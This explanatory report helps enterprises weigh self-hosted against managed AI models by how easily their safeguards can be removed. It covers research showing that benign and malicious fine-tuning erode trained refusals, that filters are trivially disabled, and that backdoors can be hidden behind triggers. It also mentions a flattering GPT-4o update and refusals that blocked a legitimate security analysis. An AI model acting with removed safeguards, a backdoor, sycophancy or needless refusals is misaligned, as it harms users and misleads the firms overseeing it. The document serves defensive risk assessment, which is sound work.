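# Removable AI safeguards in enterprise risk assessment: choosing between self-hosted and managed models

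## What model safeguards are, and who can change them

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits harmful behaviour by an AI model. Developers build some safeguards into a model during training. They, or the companies that run the model, add others around it by filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring users and closing accounts. An organisation that holds its own copy of a model can weaken or do without all of these safeguards. This matters to the many enterprises now choosing between a managed model, which a provider runs and customers reach through an app or programming interface, and a self-hosted model, which the organisation runs on infrastructure it controls. A developer's published safety tests apply to the model as it was released, and may no longer apply if the business or anyone else has been able to change it since.

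### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that downloadable models range from under a billion weights to nearly three trillion. Anyone with the files and powerful enough computers can run such a model without the developer knowing.

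OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and alter the weights, subject to the model's licence. People often call these models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, avoids the term for most of them because developers usually hold back the training code and data, and some licences restrict use.

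Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A company might collect a few thousand examples of good replies to its customers. The training software then adjusts the model's numerical weights until its replies resemble the examples. Developers teach a model safe behaviour in much the same way. They train it on demonstrations and on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to help with ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and its knowledge of tax law. The model has no separate safety component that later training would leave unchanged, so further fine-tuning can undo its safety training.

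### The layers of protection

The innermost layer is the model's learned refusal of certain requests. The weights store this learned behavior, so it protects a downloaded copy as well as a hosted one until somebody alters the downloaded copy. Even in an unaltered model, people keep finding wordings that get around it.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This holds up better under later training, but only for some kinds of behaviour. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the research so far, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering is a durable safeguard, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or the refusal of harmful requests, is not. Ordinary businesses rely mostly on safeguards for these simpler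 tendencies.

External safeguards operate outside the model. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, an output filter checks each reply before it reaches the user, and either can block or flag what it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, though they require extra computing and are somewhat vulnerable to attack. Whoever runs the system decides how strict the filters are. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a filtering platform for language models, lets an application choose for each request which categories of content to detect and how sensitively. Its hypothetical examples are a financial institution that focuses on leaked data and fraudulent advice, and a creative-writing site that turns off the filter for politics. This flexibility is useful, but it also means that changing one setting can alter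 a system's safety behaviour without any change to the weights.

Anyone who runs a model can disable its external filters, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. The UK AI Security Institute agrees in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but still sees value in releasing filters alongside open weights because they guard against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and other developers can build them into their products. For a business with mostly honest staff, accidents and casual misuse are a large part of the problem, so a filter may still be very useful even if a determined expert could remove it.

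The outermost layer is the provider's oversight of its customers. Under its usage terms, a provider can check who they are, look for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. Anthropic screens queries to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. For downloaded weights, all that remains of this layer is a licence, which still constrains firms that intend to obey it. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms offer little practical security after release.

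*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates the roles of developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner. It finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform that serves the model can persist. Those controls persist only if the fine-tuner does not also run the platform. In a self-hosted deployment, one organisation may hold every role except developer.

### Five arrangements

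Several arrangements fall between a chatbot subscription and a server in the company's own data centre, and who controls each layer depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Trained refusals: who can change them | Filters: who can change them | Monitoring, suspension and terms | Who would notice a change | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's app | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor; customers only if the app behaves differently | Vendor can, for all users at once |
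| Programming interface | Provider | Provider; customer can add its own | Provider; customer can also log its own traffic | Provider; customer if it repeats its own tests | Provider can; customer can sometimes stay on an older version for a time |
| Interface with a fine-tuning service | Provider, and customer through its training examples | Provider; customer can add its own | Provider; customer can also log its own traffic | Customer if it tests before and after; provider if it checks customers' models | Customer can return to the base model while the provider offers it |
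| Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Hosting company | Hosting company; customer can add its own | Hosting company; developer has only its licence | Hosting company; customer if it repeats its own tests | Hosting company can reload the original weights; customer can change host |
| Self-hosted model | The firm, and anyone who gains access to its weights | The firm | The firm; developer has only its licence | Nobody outside the firm; the firm only if it checks | Yes, if the firm kept a clean copy |

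With a vendor's app, the customer can change only the settings the vendor exposes. The vendor can change everything for all its customers, and can undo a bad change for all of them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI reverted to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month and whose existing copies OpenAI cannot recall.

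A programming interface lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer can add its own filters around the provider's and keep its own records, but it has no access to the model's weights. Some providers offer dated versions, which let a customer stay for a while on the version it tested. The provider may still change the filters around a dated version. The practical way to detect a change in the model or the filters is to run the same test questions at intervals.

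Customers can change a closed model if its provider offers fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and hosts an altered version for that customer alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration that fine-tuning could strip safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as from the open-weight Llama-2. With a closed model, however, the provider's filters and monitoring can stay in place around the altered version. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service, which, according to the company's *Deprecations* page, closed to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

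Using an open-weight model through a hosting company feels like using any other programming interface. However, the developer's control ended when it released the weights, so the hosting company decides which version to run and which filters, if any, to put around it. Two hosts can therefore offer a model under the same name with different safeguards. Ansari lists a deployer misstating which model it is running as a possible threat, so a customer has reason to ask for the exact version in writing. The law firm Cooley's guide for companies, *Unlocking the Weights*, adds that such hosts may offer contractual protections and established security controls, and that using them involves the usual work of managing a vendor.

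Self-hosting moves all of this inside the firm. Cooley lists access controls, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and vulnerability management among the duties the firm takes on. Nobody outside the firm will notice if the model stops refusing requests it used to refuse or a filter stops running. A firm that stored the original model files, with a digital fingerprint to prove they are intact, can reload them in minutes or hours, but this doesn't undo anything the altered model did in the meantime. The firm also has to find out about the developer's fixes and install them itself.

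### Why firms want the weights

Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says that organisations adopt open-weight models for lower costs, data privacy and greater control, and that many are not addressing the resulting risks.

The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from business applications to AI models. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) for under 4% of the spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). They cost about a tenth as much per token as the other models, or less, though their tasks were probably easier on average. Gillin reports that their share of tokens had reached 56% by August, up from 7% the previous December. The telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within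 a year, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026).

These numbers are weaker evidence for self-hosting than they look. A gateway mostly forwards requests to models hosted by others, so a firm can get much of the saving without running a model itself. Token counts also give the heaviest users the most influence. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in enterprises and were more popular in highly regulated industries.

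Regulated firms have a stronger reason to self-host, because a self-hosted model can process medical records or client files without sending them to a third party. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that firms in healthcare, law and finance often cannot use an external interface. Falconer works for Confluent, a data infrastructure company with a commercial interest in the subject, but Cooley also considers control over data a main advantage of open weights.

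Customisation matters to firms with specialised work, such as legal drafting or medical notes, and to those that serve speakers of languages the big providers neglect. Continuity matters too, because a firm that holds the weights can keep using a model after its developer stops supporting it. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the open-weight model developer Reflection, reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI usage that American enterprises buy through APIs. Of the four reasons, data location is the strongest argument for running the model in-house. A hosting company can offer the low price and often some of the customisation, and a firm gets much of the continuity just by having the right to download the weights.

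### Risk to the world and risk to the firm

Debate about open-weight models tends to mix up two questions. One is what people anywhere can do with a model's weights after its developer releases them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. Policymakers can judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose.

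A company's choice of model for sorting invoices barely affects the danger of criminal misuse, because the weights are already on the internet and a criminal can download them whether or not the company does. The company adds to the danger mainly if it publishes a derivative (a model made by altering another model's weights) with weaker safeguards than the original.

The other question is what can go wrong in the company's own deployment, which depends heavily on both the purchasing choice and how the model is used. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may do little harm sorting invoices for a few accountants, but a lot if the public can use it or it can issue payments. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, similarly divides the risks into misuse and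 accidents. The accidents include safeguards that erode during well-meant fine-tuning, and flaws that spread from one popular model into the many applications built on it.

A firm that confuses the two questions can wrongly reject a model or wrongly approve one. It may reject a model because terrorists could misuse it, although the rejection does nothing to prevent that misuse. Or it may approve a model because the developer found no dangerous biology skills, which has no bearing on how the model will respond to customers after the firm retrains it.

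### How safeguards fail inside a firm

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. When a team fine-tunes a model on harmless business data, the model can get better at its task but stop refusing some requests it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both treat this as an established effect, and experimenters have measured it. A firm can lose a safeguard even without training if engineers move a model to new servers and leave out its filter.

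An insider or intruder may make an unauthorised change. With a managed model, someone who steals a customer's credentials can misuse the account and alter the customer's settings, but cannot rewrite the provider's weights. With a self-hosted model, someone with write access to the folder where the model is stored can replace the whole model, and the replacement may behave normally in nearly every conversation.

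The firm may also start from a copy that a third party has altered. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 3 million of them, and many are derivatives of derivatives. Casper and colleagues warn that a single contributor to such a long supply chain can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, which is a hidden response that only a particular trigger sets off. Cooley advises companies to investigate the origin and licensing history of third-party weights, especially if they have been modified or passed on.

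Employees may also change a model's safeguards deliberately but without review. For example, a security team might find that a model refuses to analyse malicious code and switch to a version that does not refuse. That may be sensible for the team, but six months later a colleague might find that version on the company's servers and connect it to the customer help desk. This can happen without an attacker or a broken rule if the company never required anyone to record the change or approve it for other uses.

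Customers of managed models mostly avoid these problems, unless they use a fine-tuning service, but they face others. A provider can change the model or its filters whenever it chooses, as the GPT-4o episode showed, and the customer's earlier tests then no longer describe the system in use. Filters and refusals can also block legitimate work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its own systems in 2026, commercial models refused requests that contained the attackers' code, and the company finished the analysis on a self-hosted model.

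Finally, a customer can lose access to a model through a suspended account, a change of terms, the provider's failure or the model's routine retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Notice for preview versions may be as short as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods because of safety or compliance concerns. It will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and a firm that built on that version will have to test its application again on the replacement. A firm using an open-weight model on a hosting company's servers is less exposed to losing access, because it can take the same weights to another host or run them itself.

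## Fine-tuning for ordinary business purposes that weakens safety

A company can accidentally weaken a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it on data with no harmful content. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) demonstrated this on two now-obsolete models, one open-weight and one managed. Researchers have since found the same effect in newer models and developed ways to repair some of the damage using few resources.

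### The 2023 experiment

The open-weight model was Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has 7 billion weights. Qi and colleagues trained it themselves, using Meta's recommended settings. The managed model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned by uploading examples to OpenAI's service. The only setting they controlled there was the number of passes through the data.

To imitate a customer with no bad intentions, the researchers fine-tuned models on public datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers. Alpaca and Dolly contain many kinds of text instructions. LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only with Llama-2, teaches a language model to answer questions about images. Each fine-tuning run went through its dataset once.

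Before and after the training, the team gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of replies that received a 5.

| Model | Training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (managed) | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (managed) | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
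| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave 53 such replies out of 330, up from one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 105, up from 18. The starting rates vary a little between datasets because each had its own system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). That prompt stayed the same before and after tuning, so it cannot explain the rise.

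Deliberate attacks in the same paper did far more damage. Ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 to train on, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 89%. The accidental losses were uneven. In all the benign tests, the models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful requests. A bank that looked only at the average could miss a large drop in safety on fraud, the category it probably cares about most.

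Alpaca and Dolly are broader than most companies' training data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to office work: writing database queries, summarising chat conversations and solving arithmetic word problems. They tuned three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion weights on each task, and all nine resulting models answered more harmful requests than before. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.5% of harmful requests before tuning, 7.6% after the arithmetic, 18.5% after the database queries and 30.9% after the summaries. Its score on the database task rose from 26 to 98 out of 100, so a team that measured only that score would have missed the loss of safety.

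### Why unrelated training erodes refusals

Every example in a typical business dataset is a request followed by a helpful answer, so fine-tuning rewards compliance and never refusal. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may require conflicting changes to its weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety with little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, adjusting all the weights. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 75%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 7% to 64%.

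The team then looked inside a Llama model that they had given extra safety training. After fine-tuning on the harmless examples, the model still produced an internal signal in favour of refusing a harmful request, but a signal in favour of complying had become stronger. When the researchers copied the state of the final layer from the safe version into the tuned one, the tuned model regained 97% of its lost preference for refusing. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the last step, which turns that recognition into a refusal. This would explain why a small amount of training can weaken safety so much and can also restore it.

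The 75% figure overstates the danger to a careful firm. The same training cut Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%, and a team that checked quality would probably have rejected the model for that reason alone. The more worrying result came from LoRA, a popular and cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, 100 examples did not raise Llama's rate of harmful answers, but 5,000 examples raised it to 45% while lowering the MMLU score by only about three points, a drop that ordinary quality checks could easily miss.

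*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, throughout fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly. The weights moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful answers would have moved them. In Qwen3-8B, safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed, even though the movement of the weights was slowing. A firm that finds a partly trained model safe therefore still has to test the final version.

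### Choosing safer training examples

Some harmless training examples weaken safety more than others. Wang and colleagues scored each example by how far one training step on it would move the weights towards the harmful direction and away from the safe one. To test the scores, they sorted the examples by risk, took five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate model on each. With Qwen3-8B and the Dolly dataset, the model trained on the riskiest group answered 71% of harmful requests, and the other four answered 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The rate fell steadily from the riskiest group to the least risky in 10 of 12 such comparisons.

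A firm could use scores like these to drop the riskiest examples before training. A toxicity filter would miss those examples because they contain no toxic language. But computing the scores requires access to a model's weights and separate training runs to establish the safe and harmful directions, which is a lot of work for a company that only wants a better customer assistant. Scores computed on Llama-3.1-8B also ranked the risks correctly for Qwen3-8B. A customer of a managed model might therefore be able to score its data on a small open-weight model, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

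Guo and colleagues used two older scoring methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety, but Llama-3.1-8B still answered more than half of the harmful requests after training on those examples. They adjusted all the weights, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly used LoRA, so the training method may explain part of the difference in results. Either way, a firm that has cleaned its data still needs to test the finished model.

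### Safety in published fine-tunes

Laboratory experiments show what fine-tuning can do, but not what happens when people tune models for their own purposes. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that developers had published on Hugging Face. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, narrowed them down with a keyword filter and a language model that rated the documentation, then chose a varied group by hand. Their main comparison covers eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B and four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B. They also tested four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and four of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

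Han and Takahashi combined 15 public benchmarks into four scores from 0 to 100: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests and general ability. Higher is better on all four. In each cell below, the first number is the average difference between the tuned models and the original. The second is the further change after they applied a repair, a small correction to the weights that they computed once from the original model and added to every tuned model in the family.

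| Model family | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | −4.9 / +8.5 | −4.8 / +2.9 | +2.6 / −2.1 | −9.5 / 0.0 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | +0.7 / +3.5 | −2.3 / +9.0 | −20.1 / −1.9 | −9.2 / +0.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +1.4 / +1.3 | −8.4 / +3.9 | −3.8 / −4.4 | −13.4 / +1.6 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | −2.3 / +5.6 | +0.1 / +3.1 | −3.5 / −7.6 | −8.5 / −2.5 |

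The average loss of safety is much smaller than in the experiments, and in two of the four families the tuned models refused slightly more harmful requests than the original. The 4.9-point fall in the smallest Llama family is overstated because one of its eight models is Llama as it was before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse, not a fine-tune of the safe version. Without that model, the average fall is about 3.1 points, and one of the remaining models accounts for roughly two-thirds of that.

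Averages also hide how much worse the small Qwen derivatives became at answering harmless requests, a problem businesses are likely to notice sooner. One gained 18 points on refusing harmful requests but lost 30 on answering harmless ones. A customer assistant that refuses ordinary questions has also failed, even if its safety score has improved.

These numbers don't show how often fine-tuning causes accidental harm, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and included some whose makers had weakened the safeguards on purpose. The scoring was also noisy, so differences of two or three points mean little. Three language models judged each reply, and all three agreed on only 22% of replies. Using one judge's scores instead of the majority's could reverse the apparent effect of the repair. The study is better evidence that tuned models vary widely and that a published model's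 own safety notes are a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Repairing a model after tuning

Zhang and colleagues found that a single extra training example could restore refusals. The example, which an algorithm selected from 256 candidates, pairs a question about bypassing security checks with a short refusal. After fine-tuning on the three office-type tasks, this repair reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to zero. It brought Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B slightly below their original rates of 24% and 12%, so those two models were still far from safe. Task scores hardly changed, and the repair took a minute or two of computing time.

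The choice of safety example mattered. In a separate test on a Llama-2 model that the team had damaged on purpose, the best general refusals brought the rate to zero, while a refusal about financial advice left it at 15%. Adding many more safety examples helped little further and reduced performance on the task. Guo and colleagues also found that 10 safety examples reversed the damage from 100 harmless ones, and 50 reversed the damage from 5,000.

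Mixing safety examples into the original training data worked less well for Qi and colleagues. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 32%. With 500 safety examples added, the rate rose to 20%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

Repair can make a model too cautious. The main results in *Safety at One Shot* cover harmful answers, task performance and general ability, but not refusals of harmless requests. Han and Takahashi measured those refusals, and their repair lowered the score for answering harmless requests in all four model families, most of all in the largest model. On the 1-billion-weight Llama family, an existing repair method called SafetyLock raised the score for refusing harmful requests by 5.8 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 13.8. Han and Takahashi's repair also lowered the overall scores of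 three of the eight Llama models.

A firm should treat a repair as another modification and rerun the full set of tests. The evidence supports repair mainly for accidental damage in a model whose history the firm knows. Copies that strangers have altered may contain problems that a few refusal examples would not fix.

### Whether the results apply to large models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the largest downloadable models, and there is little evidence for larger ones. Wang and colleagues used risk scores from an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to select training data for larger versions. The 14-billion-weight version answered 55% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest data and 7% after training on the safest. For the 32-billion-weight version, the figures were 29% and 2%. The larger model may have been more robust,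 or the 8-billion-weight model's scores may have been less accurate for it.

Zhang and colleagues found that their repair worked about as quickly on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights as on smaller ones, but they had deliberately damaged those models with harmful examples. They also trained GPT-4.1, a much more capable managed model whose size OpenAI has not published, on harmless database queries. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.4%. Ten safety examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts, brought the rate back to 0%.

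Accidental loss of safeguards is not confined to tiny models, but no one can apply a percentage measured on an 8-billion-weight model to one a hundred times larger. Guo and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their findings hold for the largest models. They also tested mainly in English, so a firm that serves customers in other languages has even less evidence to rely on.

### Managed models with a fine-tuning service

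GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 both refused less often after fine-tuning, even though the customer never had access to the weights. Qi and colleagues received the harmful replies through OpenAI's interface, so any filters OpenAI had at the time did not block those replies.

For a risk assessment, a managed model with a fine-tuning service therefore counts as modifiable, even though the provider keeps its filters and can withdraw the model. The provider's published safety results describe only the base model. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls fine-tuning features "fundamentally at odds" with the safeguards in base models. It lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as having offered such features or announced plans to.

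A firm can often avoid the problem by putting instructions and relevant documents in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Qi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often gives better and more stable results and saves the cost of processing long instructions with every request. A firm may reasonably decide that these benefits justify the extra testing.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Once the service stops accepting new jobs, customers whose tuned models are retired will have to use an untuned model or move to another provider, and they will need to test again either way. OpenAI switched off the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 23 October 2026.

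### What providers' checks catch

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes three kinds of check that providers use: filtering the training data, testing the tuned model and moderating its use. Microsoft applies the first two automatically on its Azure cloud service. If the training data contain harmful content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories involved, such as violence or self-harm. If the data pass, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

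Data screening is useful for catching obvious problems. A company that trains on years of raw customer emails may not know how much abuse they contain, and a training job that fails the screen will alert it. How much a screen catches depends on its quality. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran OpenAI's general moderation tool on 100 openly harmful examples, and it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, given a written policy, flagged all 100. Screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which may be unacceptable for medical or legal records.

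Even a perfect screen for harmful content would pass Alpaca, Dolly or a file of database queries, because they contain nothing harmful. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Newer screens are designed to predict how data will affect a model instead of looking for forbidden content. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for instance, uses a language model to judge whether training on many examples like a given one would push a model towards broadly harmful behaviour, and flags such examples for removal.

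Testing the tuned model can catch safety losses that data screening misses, because it measures behaviour directly. Its main weakness is that it covers only the questions the provider asks. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful replies to 4% of their test requests, but to 63% when the requests included a hidden trigger. An honest firm is unlikely to create such a backdoor by accident. More often, a provider's general test has no questions about what a particular firm forbids, such as promising a refund or revealing a colleague's salary.

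The provider can also change its test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a developer reports that a GPT-4.1 mini model tuned to plan data analyses failed OpenAI's safety check. The developer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. A customer that keeps its own test results can more easily tell whether its model has changed or only the provider's check.

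### A release test for a tuned model

The most useful control is to run the same safety tests before and after tuning and use the results to decide whether the model goes into service. Microsoft recommends establishing a baseline and making a "go or no-go decision" from test data, and calls the process non-negotiable before production. Developers can also use its Azure platform to compare a base model and a tuned one side by side, using Microsoft's safety evaluators and their own test data.

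Suppose an insurer wants to tune a model on 2,000 past replies to customers. Before training, it assembles a fixed set of test questions. Some come from public safety benchmarks, and others test for outputs the insurer itself prohibits, such as telling a customer that a claim will succeed before anyone has assessed it, or disclosing another policyholder's details. The set also needs harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to claim for a house fire, because tuning or a later repair can make the model refuse too much. None of the test questions should appear in the training data.

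The insurer runs the questions on the original model and the tuned one, with the same system prompt, settings and judging method. If it uses an automated judge, a person should read a sample of the replies, especially those where the result changed. The insurer should test the model alone as well as the whole system with its filters. If it tests only the whole system, a good filter can hide the loss of the model's refusals until someone turns the filter off or connects the model to another application.

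The insurer should set the maximum permitted drop in safety before seeing any results, when no one yet has a finished model to defend. Each category should have its own limit. The insurer might accept one percentage point more harmful answers on general benchmarks, no disclosures of personal data, and two points more refusals of harmless questions. It also needs an absolute limit, because otherwise five rounds of tuning that each lowered safety by one point would all pass, leaving the model five points worse than the original.

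Finally, the insurer keeps a version it can return to. On its own servers, it keeps the original weights and the last approved tuned version, with their system prompts and filter settings. If it used LoRA, it can detach the added weights. On a managed service, it keeps the previous tuned model available and checks when the provider will retire the base model. Someone should practise the switch before an emergency. Every new round of tuning needs the full test again, even if the data have barely changed, because the training method and settings also affect how much safety is lost.

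### How many test questions are enough

A small test can detect a large decline in safety but can miss a modest one. Suppose the insurer writes 30 questions that tempt the model to promise payment too early, and both the original model and the tuned one answer all of them properly. The tuned model might still make an improper promise in reply to 5% of such questions, because a model with that failure rate would get a perfect score about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

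If the true failure rate is p and the test has n independent questions, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | Chance that 30 questions show no failure | 100 questions | 330 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 16% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The last row is roughly Llama-2's failure rate after training on Alpaca. A test of thirty questions would almost certainly reveal a rate that high, but it would miss a 1% rate about three times in four. At 1%, an assistant that handles 10,000 such questions a month would make about 100 improper promises.

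As a rule of thumb, if n questions produce no failures, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Thirty clean answers rule out rates above roughly 10%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. If the insurer's limit is 2%, the firm needs about 150 questions without a failure.

Comparing two versions is harder when the original model already fails sometimes. If the original gives 5 bad answers to 100 questions and the tuned version gives 8, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 8%, the insurer would need about 1,060 questions for each version, if it treated the two sets of results as independent and used the usual 5% significance threshold.

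A company can better judge the effect of tuning by giving the model the same questions before and after, then looking at which answers changed. If five questions failed both times and three more failed only after tuning, all three changes were for the worse. If tuning were as likely to fix an answer as to spoil one, that would happen one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of harm. Eight changes, all for the worse, would happen by chance only once in 256.

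These calculations assume that the questions differ from one another and resemble what users will ask. Ten rewordings of one question test far less than ten separate questions. The insurer can collect more varied questions from its complaints records and from staff who deal with difficult customers. It can then focus most of its effort on the few outputs that would cost it the most.

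## OpenAI's gpt-oss and tests of how safeguards survive tampering

Fine-tuning for ordinary purposes can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model also has to consider people who will weaken them on purpose. In August 2025 OpenAI published a test of what such people could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

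### OpenAI's worst-case study

The model has 117 billion weights and can run on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so many firms could host it themselves. Before its release, developers had mostly reported how often a new open-weight model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that such tests cover only the version the developer releases. They simulated an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch.

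The team used OpenAI's own training systems to teach the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The team also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, but OpenAI released neither version.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

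The team compared the altered model with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, which the company had judged below High. They also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Biology test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open models |
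|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | About the same |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better than all three |

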